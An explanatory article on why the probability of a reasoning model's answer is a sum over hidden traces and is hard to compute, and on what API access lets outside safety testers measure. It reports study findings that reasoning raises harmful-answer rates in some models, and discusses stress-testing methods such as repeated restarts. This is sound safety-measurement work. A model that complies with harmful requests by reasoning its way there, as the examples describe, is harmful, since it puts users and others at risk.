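# Answer probabilities in reasoning models with hidden chains of thought

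## What is the probability of a reasoning model's answer?

A language model assigns probabilities to text, and software uses them to draw a reply at random, a few characters at a time. The same question can therefore get a refusal on one run and full instructions on the next. The probability of an answer is the chance that this random process ends in that answer. If a model answers directly, anyone who can read its internal probabilities can compute this chance for any answer, including one the model has never produced. But many current models first write out reasoning, which the user often never sees, and the probability of the answer then depends on all the reasoning the model might have written.

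### Token probabilities and the chain rule

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for Alibaba's Qwen models, which papers on this subject often use, has 151,643 entries. At each step the network computes a score for every token on the list, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end.

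Write x for the prompt and y for the reply, a string of tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ with the end token last. The chain rule of probability gives

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model gives probability 0.9 to "Paris", then 0.8 to a full stop, then 0.95 to the end token. The reply "Paris." has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. We can calculate this without sampling by feeding the text to the network and reading off the factors. Long replies have tiny probabilities even when they are typical of the model. For example, a reply of 200 tokens with probability 0.9 each has a probability of about seven in ten billion. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying the factors themselves.

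The result is exact only for a particular model under particular sampling settings. Qwen's recommended settings keep just the 20 most probable tokens at each step, so a reply that includes a token outside those 20 at any step has probability zero. The hardware also adds some noise. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran the same text through the same Qwen weights and got slightly different probabilities when the server was handling other requests in the same batch. These effects complicate comparisons between servers, but for a model that answers directly, p(y|x) is still a product of n numbers, all of which are available.

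### Reasoning traces and the answer marginal

A reasoning trace is ordinary text. Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning* that models are trained to write their working between special marker tokens before the final answer, and that the surrounding software uses these markers to separate the working from the answer. Users can read the traces of models with downloadable weights, but companies that keep their weights private usually hide the traces.

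Write z for the trace and keep y for the final answer alone. The division is a convention about where to cut. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, cut at the marker that closes the reasoning, and point out that the model still assigns its probability to the whole sequence. So the chain rule works as before on trace and answer together:

p(z, y|x) = p(z|x) × p(y|x, z).

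This is the probability of one complete transcript. The probability of the answer is something else, because the same answer can follow many different traces. To get it one has to go through every trace the model could write, multiply the probability of the trace by the probability of the answer after that trace, and add up the products:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) × p(y|x, z).

Statisticians call this kind of sum a marginal, and this one is the answer marginal. The idea is older than current reasoning models. The 2023 paper *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* already treated the chain of thought as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that helps to produce the outcome without being part of it. The sum has far too many terms to compute in full.

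To see how the sum behaves, suppose the traces for some prompt fall into three kinds, and that all traces of the same kind give a certain harmful answer the same probability. In the first kind, the model decides early to refuse. In the second, it goes back and forth between refusing and complying. In the third, which is rare, it reasons its way to complying.

| Kind of trace | Probability of the kind | Probability of the answer after it | Product | Share of the total |
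|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses early | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 3% |
| Wavers | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.0078 | 45% |
| Talks itself into complying | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 | 52% |
| All traces | 1.00 | | 0.0174 | 100% |

The answer marginal is 0.0174, or about one run in 57. Roughly half of it comes from a kind of trace that the model writes one time in a hundred. Without these traces, the total falls to 0.0084. If further training doubled their frequency to 0.02 at the expense of early refusals, the marginal would rise by about half, to 0.0264, even though 99 traces in 100 would be of the same kind as before.

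The last column is the posterior over traces, p(z|x, y). This is the distribution of traces among the runs that produce the answer, and it can differ greatly from the distribution over all traces. In this example, early refusals make up 60% of all traces but 3% of those that end in the harmful answer.

### Three numbers that are easily confused

Someone who asks for "the probability of the answer" from a reasoning model may get any of three numbers.

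The probability of the answer with reasoning switched off differs from the answer marginal, which sums over reasoning traces. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes the marginal with a capital P and keeps the model's ordinary symbol for the first quantity, which it calls the non-thinking probability. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) also gives the marginal its own symbol, to distinguish it from the result of querying the model directly. Separate symbols are useful because both quantities would otherwise be written p(y|x), and the non-thinking one is much easier to compute.

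Another is the conditional answer probability, p(y|x, z), for one trace that the model has written. The chain rule gives its exact value once the trace is known, but that value applies only to that trace. In the toy case, a tester who draws a single trace will get 0.001 most of the time, which is about a seventeenth of the marginal probability. The tester will get 0.02 fairly often, which is close to the marginal, and 0.9 once in a hundred draws. The marginal is the average of these three values, weighted by how often each occurs.

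The third is the answer marginal itself. It is the one that describes what users will meet when reasoning is on.

In a setup for DeepSeek's models that Ronacher describes, the software disables reasoning by writing the closing marker itself at the start of the reply, so the model begins with its scratchpad already closed. The probability of an answer with reasoning switched off is then the conditional probability p(y|x, z), where z is the empty trace. With reasoning on, the model may hardly ever write an empty trace, in which case this term adds almost nothing to the sum. The table above doesn't help in estimating p(y|x, z) for the empty trace.

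Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a fairly clean test of how far apart the two numbers are in practice, because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the share of unsafe answers at four model sizes. Turning reasoning on raised it from 47.1% to 52.8% at 0.6 billion parameters, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4 billion and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. In paired tests on prompts with a recorded answer in both modes, the difference at 8 billion narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports the same comparison on 2,000 harmful queries, scored by an automatic judge. The rate of harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% at 8 billion parameters, from 32.3% to 35.6% at 14 billion and from 30.9% to 41.5% at 32 billion.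 These are averages over many prompts, so the gaps on single prompts could be much larger, in either direction.

The gap does not seem to always have the same sign, so the switched-off number can't be assumed to be a floor. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared the two modes in the same Qwen3 family and found that reasoning increased risk in the smallest model and in the largest, with 235 billion parameters, but made the middle sizes safer, with more refusals and less usable detail in the answers. The result for the middle sizes is hard to reconcile with the increases at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters above, though different prompts and scoring may explain the disagreement. Either way, correcting the switched-off number in a fixed direction is not a reliable way to estimate the marginal.

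Switching off a model's reasoning mode does not always stop it from reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) includes an example in which Qwen3-8B, given a competition mathematics problem, left its reasoning block empty as instructed but then reasoned in the visible reply, even writing "wait". The chain rule still gives the exact probability of that whole visible reply. But the probability that the model reaches a particular result is again a sum, this time over all the visible replies that reach it.

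### Why safety researchers want the number

Answer probabilities matter partly for measuring rare harm. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model receiving a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produces about one harmful output a day. Small tests miss such rare outputs. On 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B, which answers without a reasoning trace, complied with 1.6% when it always chose the most probable next token, but 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random samples. Even large samples have a limit. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when a probability is far below 1/n, a tester with n samples nearly always counts zero and cannot tell 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. (They study random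 prompts given to a deterministic model, but the difficulty is the same for random answers to one prompt.) Answer probabilities also matter because the proofs behind some safety methods take them as given. Consensus sampling, which Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) present in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compares the probabilities that several models give to the same candidate answer, and assumes that p(y|x) can be evaluated for any candidate.

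Harm is seldom a matter of one exact string. A dangerous set of instructions stays dangerous with the sentences reordered or a synonym swapped in. The quantity of interest is therefore usually the harmful-answer probability, the total over a set U of answers that count as harmful:

p(U|x) = Σ_{y in U} p(y|x) = Σ_{y in U} Σ_z p(z|x) × p(y|x, z).

In work on rare harm, U is typically the set of outputs that a judge, often another language model, would mark as harmful, and nobody lists them all. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to estimate the probability that a query elicits useful instructions for making a dangerous substance. Scoring one fixed sentence took a single pass through the network, but that score may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions in some other form. Checking whether a random output contained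 useful instructions came closer to measuring this but required repeated sampling, so for most of their experiments they used quantities they could compute directly from token probabilities.

So even a model that answers directly does not give p(U|x) exactly. It gives the exact probability of each wording, but computing p(U|x) still requires a sum over wordings. With a reasoning trace, the probability of each wording is itself a sum over possible traces, so the exact p(y|x) is no longer available even for one wording. This matters for consensus sampling, which needs p(y|x) for each candidate it draws. It does not need the value of p(U|x), because its guarantee covers every possible U at once.

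### Kinds of access

How much someone can learn about these quantities depends on their access to the model. Sampling access lets them only draw outputs. Likelihood access lets them obtain the probability the model assigns to an output they choose. Prefix access, or rewinding, lets them restart generation from a chosen point in a text. White-box access gives them the weights and internal activations.

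*Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, a 2025 review, distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access to a model, where grey-box access returns some extra information, such as the probability of the output. In *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, Rege (2026) separates which prefixes a user can give the model from what the user sees at those prefixes. Many commercial interfaces return the log-probabilities of the tokens they have just generated. This is often mistaken for likelihood access, but the user cannot submit a text of their own to be scored. Rege proves that even with such extra information, the user still has to reach the informative part of the model's behaviour by chance.

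Prefix access is stronger than it may sound. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) calls a model prefix-specifiable if, for any prompt and any partial reply, one can build a new prompt from which the model continues just as it would have after writing that partial reply itself. Most popular models meet the condition, since each next token depends only on the tokens before it. If the interface also shows the full next-token distribution at each prefix, Price and colleagues observe, n queries give the exact probability of any text of n tokens. (Their own term "sample access" already includes a free choice of prefix, so it is more generous than sampling access in the sense above.)

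For a model that answers directly, likelihood access is therefore enough to compute p(y|x), and so is prefix access with the distributions visible. For a reasoning model, the same queries give p(z, y|x), the joint probability of a single trace and answer. The probability of the answer is the sum of these terms over all possible traces. With white-box access, any individual term can be computed, but the full sum generally can't be. Even a company that wanted to publish the probability of each answer would therefore generally not have that number.

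## Why can the sum over reasoning traces not be computed exactly?

Each extra token multiplies the number of possible traces by the size of the vocabulary. With Qwen's vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁵¹ sequences of only ten tokens. Keeping just the 20 most probable tokens at each step doesn't help much, because a trace of 1,000 tokens can still take 20¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with 1,302 digits. Even if there were only two possible tokens at 100 places in the trace and one everywhere else, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ traces, or about 10³⁰. A computer that scored a billion traces every second would need about 40 trillion years to score them all.

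The same growth appears in much simpler questions. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) points out that finding the probability that a text of T tokens ends in the word "love" requires summing over roughly |V|ᵀ sequences, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If the model chose every token independently of the others, a single lookup would be enough.

### Merging paths

A sum with a huge number of terms can still be easy to compute. Hidden Markov models are the standard example. Such a model describes a sequence using an unseen state that changes at random at each step, and the next state depends only on the current one. With 10 states and 1,000 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible paths. But all paths that are in the same state at the same step have the same probabilities for later steps, so we can merge them. We keep a running total for each state, the probability of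 all paths that have reached it, and update the ten totals at each step. Each update takes 100 multiplications, so the whole sum takes about 100,000. Computer scientists call this technique dynamic programming.

Dynamic programming fails for a language model because each next token depends on the whole text so far. The model may continue two traces differently if they differ in one early word, even when they end in the same sentence, so merging them would introduce an error. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024), a thesis on sums of this kind, concludes that dynamic programming does not apply to neural sequence models.

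This rules out one shortcut, but a cleverer one might exist. Complexity theory gives a reason to think that no shortcut works for every prompt.

### A proof by counting solutions

Take a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, such as

(a or b) and (b or not c).

Five of the eight ways to assign true or false to the three variables satisfy the formula: the four in which b is true, and the one in which a is true and the other two are false. Checking a single assignment is quick, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments, and nobody knows a method that quickly counts the satisfying ones for every formula.

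NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Deciding whether a formula has any satisfying assignment is NP-hard. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, in which the task is to find the number of solutions, and #P-hard is defined analogously. Counting satisfying assignments is #P-hard. It is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because knowing the count answers that question too. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for either problem, but nobody has proved it.

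Now give a reasoning model a prompt x that contains a formula φ with n variables. The model writes n random bits as its trace z, one for each variable, then puts them into the formula and answers "yes" if they satisfy it and "no" if they don't. Each string of bits has probability 1/2ⁿ. The conditional answer probability p(yes|x, z) is 1 if z satisfies φ and 0 otherwise. The answer marginal is therefore

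p(yes|x) = Σ_z (1/2ⁿ) × p(yes|x, z) = #φ / 2ⁿ,

where #φ is the number of satisfying assignments. For the formula above it is 5/8, or 0.625.

Multiplying p(yes|x) by 2ⁿ gives #φ, so computing the answer marginal exactly is #P-hard, even though each run of the model is short and takes little compute. Deciding whether the marginal is greater than zero is NP-hard, because it would settle whether φ has a satisfying assignment.

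*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) sets the probability of an answer given the trace to 0 or 1 for ordinary question answering. For example, the answer might count as "(a)" if the trace ends with "The answer is (a)."

The proof also needs a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, that can follow the procedure. The model can write the working needed to check the formula into the trace after the random bits. Because the bits determine this working, it makes the traces longer but does not add to their number. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes how transformers can simulate a general-purpose computer in this way, using the generated tokens as memory. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, restate a theorem that covers this case: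 polynomially many reasoning steps are enough to evaluate any logical circuit of polynomial size, if a different model is allowed for each input length.

The construction uses probabilities of exactly 0, 1/2 and 1, but softmax gives every token a probability above 0. Common sampling settings can still produce these exact values. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold and discards the rest. If only one token remains, it has probability 1, and if two remain with equal scores, each has probability 1/2. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) uses this to construct a single fixed transformer for which a question about bounding a probability is complete for NP^PP, a class that combines the search in NP with a form of counting.

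The sum is hard to compute exactly even without such settings. If the model gives the wrong verdict with a known probability ε, then p(yes|x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × #φ/2ⁿ, and we can still solve for #φ. In the example, ε = 0.01 gives p(yes|x) = 0.6225, so #φ = 5.

The closest published proof for language models concerns sums over tokenizations, not reasoning traces. A model can write the same string with different tokens, such as "Tok" + "ens" or "Tok" + "en" + "s" for "Tokens", so the probability of a string is a sum over all the ways to split it. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that computing this sum is #P-hard. The proof uses a string of "abc" blocks followed by a "d" for each clause of a Boolean formula. Each block can be split as "a" + "bc" or "ab" + "c", so the choice of split encodes one bit. The proof then defines a model that gives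 each "d" a high probability if the bits satisfy its clause and a low probability if they don't. The paper also shows that deciding whether any single split exceeds a given probability is NP-complete, so it isn't safe to assume that one can find the largest terms of such a sum and ignore the rest.

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* notes that it is also intractable to sample traces from the posterior p(z|x, y), which would show how the model arrives at an answer. For the formula, the posterior given the answer "yes" is uniform over the satisfying assignments, so a single draw would solve the formula.

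The model also cannot find the exact probability by thinking longer. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) proves that a polynomial number of reasoning tokens is not enough to solve certain #P-complete counting problems unless polynomial-size circuits can solve every problem in #P, which few researchers expect. The same limit applies to a model reasoning about its own answer probability.

All of this assumes that the trace has a maximum length. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) relates such models to probabilistic Turing machines, idealized computers that make random choices and may run forever. If a trace of unlimited length could simulate any program, and the model answered "yes" only once the program had stopped, then determining whether p(yes|x) > 0 would require determining whether the program can stop. No algorithm can do that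 for every program. Real systems cap the length of the trace, so the sum has finitely many terms and the only obstacle is the time needed to compute it.

### Additive and relative error

These proofs concern the exact value, but an approximation is enough for many purposes. How hard the value is to approximate depends on the kind of error we can accept.

An estimate has additive error 0.01 if it lies within 0.01 of the true probability. Plain sampling achieves this with little computation. By a standard inequality, the share of "yes" answers in about 18,400 independent runs is within 0.01 of p(yes|x) with at least 95% confidence. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of possible traces, so sampling works as well for the satisfiability prompt as for any other.

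An additive error of 0.01 is too large to be useful when a harmful answer is rare. If the true probability p is one in a million, an estimate of zero is well within that tolerance. The estimate needs a small relative error, so that it lies between (1 − ε)p and (1 + ε)p. By the complexity-theory definition that Xu and Sato give, a randomized method is efficient in this sense if its running time is polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and log(1/δ), where δ is the chance that the estimate falls outside this range.

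No such method exists in the worst case, under standard assumptions. An estimate with relative error below 100% must be zero when p is zero and positive when p is positive, so we could use it to decide whether the formula has a satisfying assignment. With 100 variables and a single satisfying assignment, p(yes|x) is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The expected number of draws between hits is 1/p, as Phan and colleagues note for their own sampler, which here is about 10³⁰. A tester would therefore see no "yes" in any realistic number of runs, just as with a formula that has no solution.

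For a closely related kind of sum, this difficulty does not depend on having probabilities of exactly zero. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) constructs a distribution over strings in which the probability of the next symbol is a sum over all possible continuations. Under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time method, even a randomized one, can always get within a constant factor of these probabilities, even when every string has positive probability.

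For the same prompt, the probability of one answer can be much harder to estimate than that of the other. In the usual hard formulas, each clause joins three variables by "or", so a random assignment violates any given clause one time in eight. The probability of "no" is therefore at least 1/8, and plain sampling can estimate it with a small relative error. Only the probability of "yes" is hard to estimate this way, because it may be extremely small.

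Rarity alone does not make solutions hard to count approximately. For example, a formula may list alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a set of conditions joined by "and". Counting its solutions exactly is still #P-hard, but Xu and Sato cite an efficient randomized method that estimates the count with small relative error, however rare the solutions are. The method draws assignments that satisfy one of the alternatives, then corrects for those that satisfy several. This works because the formula lists the conditions that produce solutions. There is usually no such list of the traces that lead to harmful answers, so importance sampling depends heavily on the choice of proposal.

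### Easy to sample, hard to evaluate

Researchers studied the gap between sampling from a distribution and computing its probabilities long before reasoning models existed. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) defines a generator as a circuit that turns random bits into samples from a distribution, and an evaluator as a circuit that takes an output and returns its probability. The paper describes distributions that have small generators but do not have small evaluators unless #P problems have small circuits.

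The example is a circuit, which is simpler than a language model. It has hidden random bits b₁, …, bₙ and another hidden random bit sᵢⱼ for each pair bᵢ, bⱼ. For each pair, it outputs sᵢⱼ and the value of "sᵢⱼ or bᵢ or bⱼ". Any formula made up of clauses of the form "bᵢ or bⱼ" corresponds to one particular output, in which sᵢⱼ is 0 for pairs in the formula and 1 for all others, and every "or" is 1. Pairs outside the formula impose no condition on the b bits, because sᵢⱼ = 1 already makes the "or" 1. For pairs in the formula, at least one of bᵢ and bⱼ has to be 1. The probability of this output is therefore 1/2^ℓ times the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, where ℓ is the total number of pairs. Computing this probability exactly would give the number of satisfying assignments, and counting those is #P-complete.

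The hidden bits correspond to the trace and the output to the answer. The circuit is the same for all formulas of a given size, because the formula is encoded in the output whose probability we ask for. So answer probabilities can be hard to compute even if the system does no logical reasoning and the prompt never changes. Kearns and colleagues also give an algorithm that reconstructs the generating circuit from samples when each gate has few inputs. Someone can therefore know the circuit completely and still be unable to compute the probabilities of its outputs, and someone with white-box access to a reasoning model is in a similar position.

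Lin and colleagues apply the distinction to language models by comparing model families by what each makes easy to compute. The table adds the circuits to their comparison.

| Kind of distribution | Fast to sample? | Fast to evaluate? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that answers directly | Yes | Yes |
| Language model with hidden text before the answer | Yes | Not in general |
| Energy-based model, which scores whole strings | Not in general | Only up to an unknown constant |
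| Circuits of "or" gates | Yes | Not in general |
| Circuits of parity gates, which test whether a sum of bits is odd | Yes | Yes |

Sampling is not always the easier task. Naor, in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, describes distributions for which the reverse holds.

Lin and colleagues prove that, for a model with hidden text, even deciding whether a string has nonzero probability can be NP-complete. They also note that computing the probability of a model's next output can take more than polynomial time when the model writes intermediate text first, as in "self-talk", a forerunner of today's reasoning traces.

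The difficulty arises only when the hidden text comes before the answer and influences it. If the model gives its answer first and then writes a hidden explanation, the probabilities of all possible explanations add up to one, so they drop out of the sum and the chain rule gives the probability of the answer as before.

### Typical prompts and tractable cases

A hardness proof of this kind means that no fast method works for every prompt, assuming the usual conjectures, but the prompts people actually send may still be easy. For example, Geh and colleagues prove that summing over the ways to split a string into tokens is #P-hard, yet in their experiments a single term usually accounts for nearly all of the sum. Llama 2 can split "Tokens" in 52 ways, and the standard split has an overwhelming share of the probability. On short strings for which they could compute the whole sum, the standard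 split alone came very close to the total. The dominant split isn't always the standard one. For "Hypnopaturist", the standard split had 0.04% of the probability and another split had 99.48%.

Reasoning traces are unlikely to be easy in the same way. A prompt has no standard trace, and any particular trace of a few thousand tokens usually has a tiny probability. The sum can be easy for other reasons. If nearly every trace for an arithmetic question leads to the same result, the answer marginal is close to one and a few hundred runs will show it. Less is known about rare answers. Lin and colleagues point out that most questions about the average difficulty of NP-complete problems remain open, and the proofs above don't settle whether a typical harmful request is easy or hard. The proofs also describe how the required computation grows as inputs get longer. *Seeing vs. Counting* warns that,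 for its own counting problems, such a result does not predict what a finite model does at a particular size.

The sum can be computed exactly under some restrictions. The simplest is to keep the trace very short. With 20 candidate tokens at each of three steps, there are 8,000 traces, and a computer can score them all. If the trace is deterministic, the sum reduces to a single term, though a real system may not be deterministic enough for this to apply.

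Another option is to make the reasoning pass through a small set of intermediate states. Suppose the software makes the model write three tokens, reduces them to one of ten labels, deletes the tokens and has the model continue from only the prompt and the label. Paths that reach the same label at the same stage then have the same probabilities for whatever follows, so they can again be merged. A hundred such stages need at most 100 × 10 × 20³ = 8 million short evaluations, instead of a sum over 20³⁰⁰ traces. However, if the model could write a long paragraph between labels, computing the probability of moving from one label to the next would itself require an intractable sum.

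Researchers have also made the sum tractable by making simplifying assumptions. *Chaining Simultaneous Thoughts for Numerical Reasoning* (2022) assumes that the parts of a calculation are independent of each other, which lets dynamic programming add up the hidden structures in polynomial time. The paper calls this assumption "strong (but risky)". Such restrictions tend to reduce performance. Lin and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models with tractable sums did worse than models without them.

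## What can an outsider ask of today's reasoning models?

Most outside testers reach a commercial model through an API, which lets a program send a prompt to the company's servers and receive a reply. The company decides what else comes with the reply. As of late 2026, the newest reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic return the answer and, on request, a summary of the reasoning, but not token probabilities or the trace. Testers therefore have little more than sampling access.

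### Log-probabilities

*Using logprobs* (OpenAI, 2023) showed developers how to get the probability of a whole reply by adding up the log-probabilities (logarithms of the token probabilities) that OpenAI's API returned. This worked because the GPT-4 models in the guide wrote no hidden reasoning.

A reply in the developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI has offered no log-probabilities for any reasoning model since its first, o1-preview. That seems right when the models are reasoning, but some have returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have a "reasoning effort" setting that controls how many reasoning tokens the model writes, with "none" as the lowest value. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, requests for log-probabilities from these two models work at "none" and return an error at any other value, while the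 original GPT-5 models always return an error. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, but requests for two or more alternative tokens at each position failed on the last three.

The exception no longer applies to the current generation of models. The migration steps in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* are to delete the log-probability parameters from every request and change the reasoning effort from "none" to "low".

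Where the exception still applies, the tester gets the probability of a reply with reasoning off, which can be higher or lower than the answer marginal. OpenAI also suggests asking GPT-5.4 to outline its steps when effort is "none". The outline is then visible text with its own log-probabilities, so the tester gets the joint probability of one outline and the answer that follows it, but not the answer's total probability over all outlines.

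If OpenAI returned log-probabilities for its reasoning models' answers, a tester would get p(y|x, z) for a trace they can't see, and only for the answer the model happened to write. In the toy example from the first section, the harmful answer has a marginal probability of 0.0174. If a tester averaged the reported probabilities over the runs that end in this answer, they would get about 0.47, or 27 times the marginal, because just over half of these runs come from the rare traces after which the answer has probability 0.9. To estimate the marginal, the tester would also need the harmful answer's probability on all the other runs. A list of alternative tokens could supply it for a one-word answer, but not for a page of instructions.

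An overview of the main APIs, published by O'Reilly, reports that Google returns probabilities for the 20 most probable tokens at each position and that Anthropic has never returned any. Its claim that OpenAI returns none for GPT-5 models is too broad, given the exception above. Anthropic accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but a 2025 version of its *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* lists the log-probability parameter as "Ignored".

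### The trace and its summary

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that the API doesn't show reasoning tokens, though customers pay for them and can ask for a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* sets out similar rules for Claude. A second model writes the summary, and no setting returns the raw trace. The newest models leave out even the summary unless the developer asks for it, and some of them may refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and Anthropic switched to summaries with Claude 4.

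A summary cannot replace z in the chain rule, because many different traces could share the same summary. But OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens for each reply (1,024 out of 1,186 output tokens in its example), so a tester can at least check whether harmful answers tend to follow short traces or long ones.

All three companies also return encrypted data, which a developer stores and sends back with the next message so that the model has its earlier reasoning available. Anthropic puts an encrypted copy of the full reasoning in a field called the signature. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes Google's signature as an encrypted representation of the model's "internal reasoning state". Every reasoning step comes with a signature, but the summary may be empty.

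Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have none of these restrictions. OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, writes its trace in plain text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host the model to return that text by default, but says OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". DeepSeek also publishes weights, so testers who run its models on their own hardware don't depend on what DeepSeek's API returns. They can read every trace, compute the probability of any given trace and answer, and start generation from any point. They still can't sum over all possible traces to get an answer's total probability.

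### Settings a tester cannot change

The answer marginal depends on how much reasoning the model does. Ronacher points out that the effort setting of gpt-oss is a line in the prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". Anthropic also writes the thinking settings and effort level into Claude's prompt. Changing the effort therefore changes the prompt x, so the same question has a different answer marginal at each level. A tester who reports a rate of harmful answers needs to report the effort level too.

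On several models the tester can't switch reasoning off for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 reject requests to turn it off. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts them, except at the two highest effort levels. Google Cloud lists "minimal" as the lowest level for many Gemini models and "low" as the lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Minimal" is close to no reasoning but doesn't guarantee none. Even with reasoning on, Claude can skip it for simple requests, so the empty trace may be a large term in the sum for those prompts.

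The companies have also fixed the sampling settings. Developers could once raise the temperature, which flattens the token probabilities and makes unusual replies more common. OpenAI now tells them to omit the temperature from requests to GPT-6.2, and Anthropic's newest models return an error for any value other than the default. Anthropic also fixes the nucleus sampling threshold at 0.99, which can exclude rare answers that the weights alone would allow. An outsider can therefore estimate how often API users will get an answer, but not how often the same weights would produce it under other settings.

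### Restarting from inside a trace

With prefix access, a tester submits part of a reply and the model continues from there. A reasoning model's reply begins with its trace, and a tester who cannot see the trace cannot submit its first half. Hiding the trace therefore also removes prefix access.

The APIs also prevent the tester from writing their own trace. Anthropic used to offer prefilling, in which the developer writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there. It never allowed prefilling together with reasoning, and models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject prefilling altogether. According to O'Reilly, no major provider lets developers prefill or write reasoning tokens.

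The encrypted reasoning does allow a limited kind of restart. Suppose Claude reasons, then pauses to call a tool, such as a weather service. The developer sends back the tool's result with the encrypted reasoning, and Claude continues. Anthropic's published rules don't seem to prevent a tester from sending the same result and reasoning 50 times and counting the answers. Each answer's share of the total would estimate its probability given that reasoning, which the tester can't read. But the tester can't choose the restart point, because Anthropic requires developers to return each block of reasoning whole and unaltered.

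A tester might also want to keep the reasoning and change the prompt, to see which of the two the answer depends on. Anthropic and OpenAI both blocked this in 2026. On the Claude models covered by Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API returns an error if anything before a block of reasoning changes, unless the developer agrees to have the block removed. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI drops the reasoning after such an edit.

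In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) show what a tester can learn with full prefix access. They took traces from small open-weight Qwen3 models, mostly on mathematics problems, and split each into steps at the blank lines. At every step they restarted the model 50 times and recorded how often it reached the same final answer as the original run. This share estimates the probability of the answer given the prompt and the trace so far, which goes from the answer marginal before the first step to the conditional answer probability p(y|x, z) after the last.

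In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. Only the second remark changed the probability of the final answer, though the two look equally important. It raised the probability from about 52% to about 94% because it led the model to find a sign error. Jumps this large were uncommon. For the smallest model with its reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps in the main test set clearly moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points, and the share was even lower with the mode on.

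The method can also show that a trace had little influence on the answer. Du and colleagues asked a model 100 questions about whether someone had behaved wrongly. In 58% of the responses, at least one step clearly changed the probability of the answer. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, the share fell to 15%. In one example with the hint, the model was almost certain to give its final answer from the start, and the reasoning did not change that probability.

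Fifty restarts give only a rough estimate. When the true probability is one half, the typical error is about seven percentage points, and an answer with a probability of one in a thousand would appear in only about one in 20 batches of 50. Restarting 50 times at each step also takes a lot of computation, since a 300-step trace needs 15,000 continuations.

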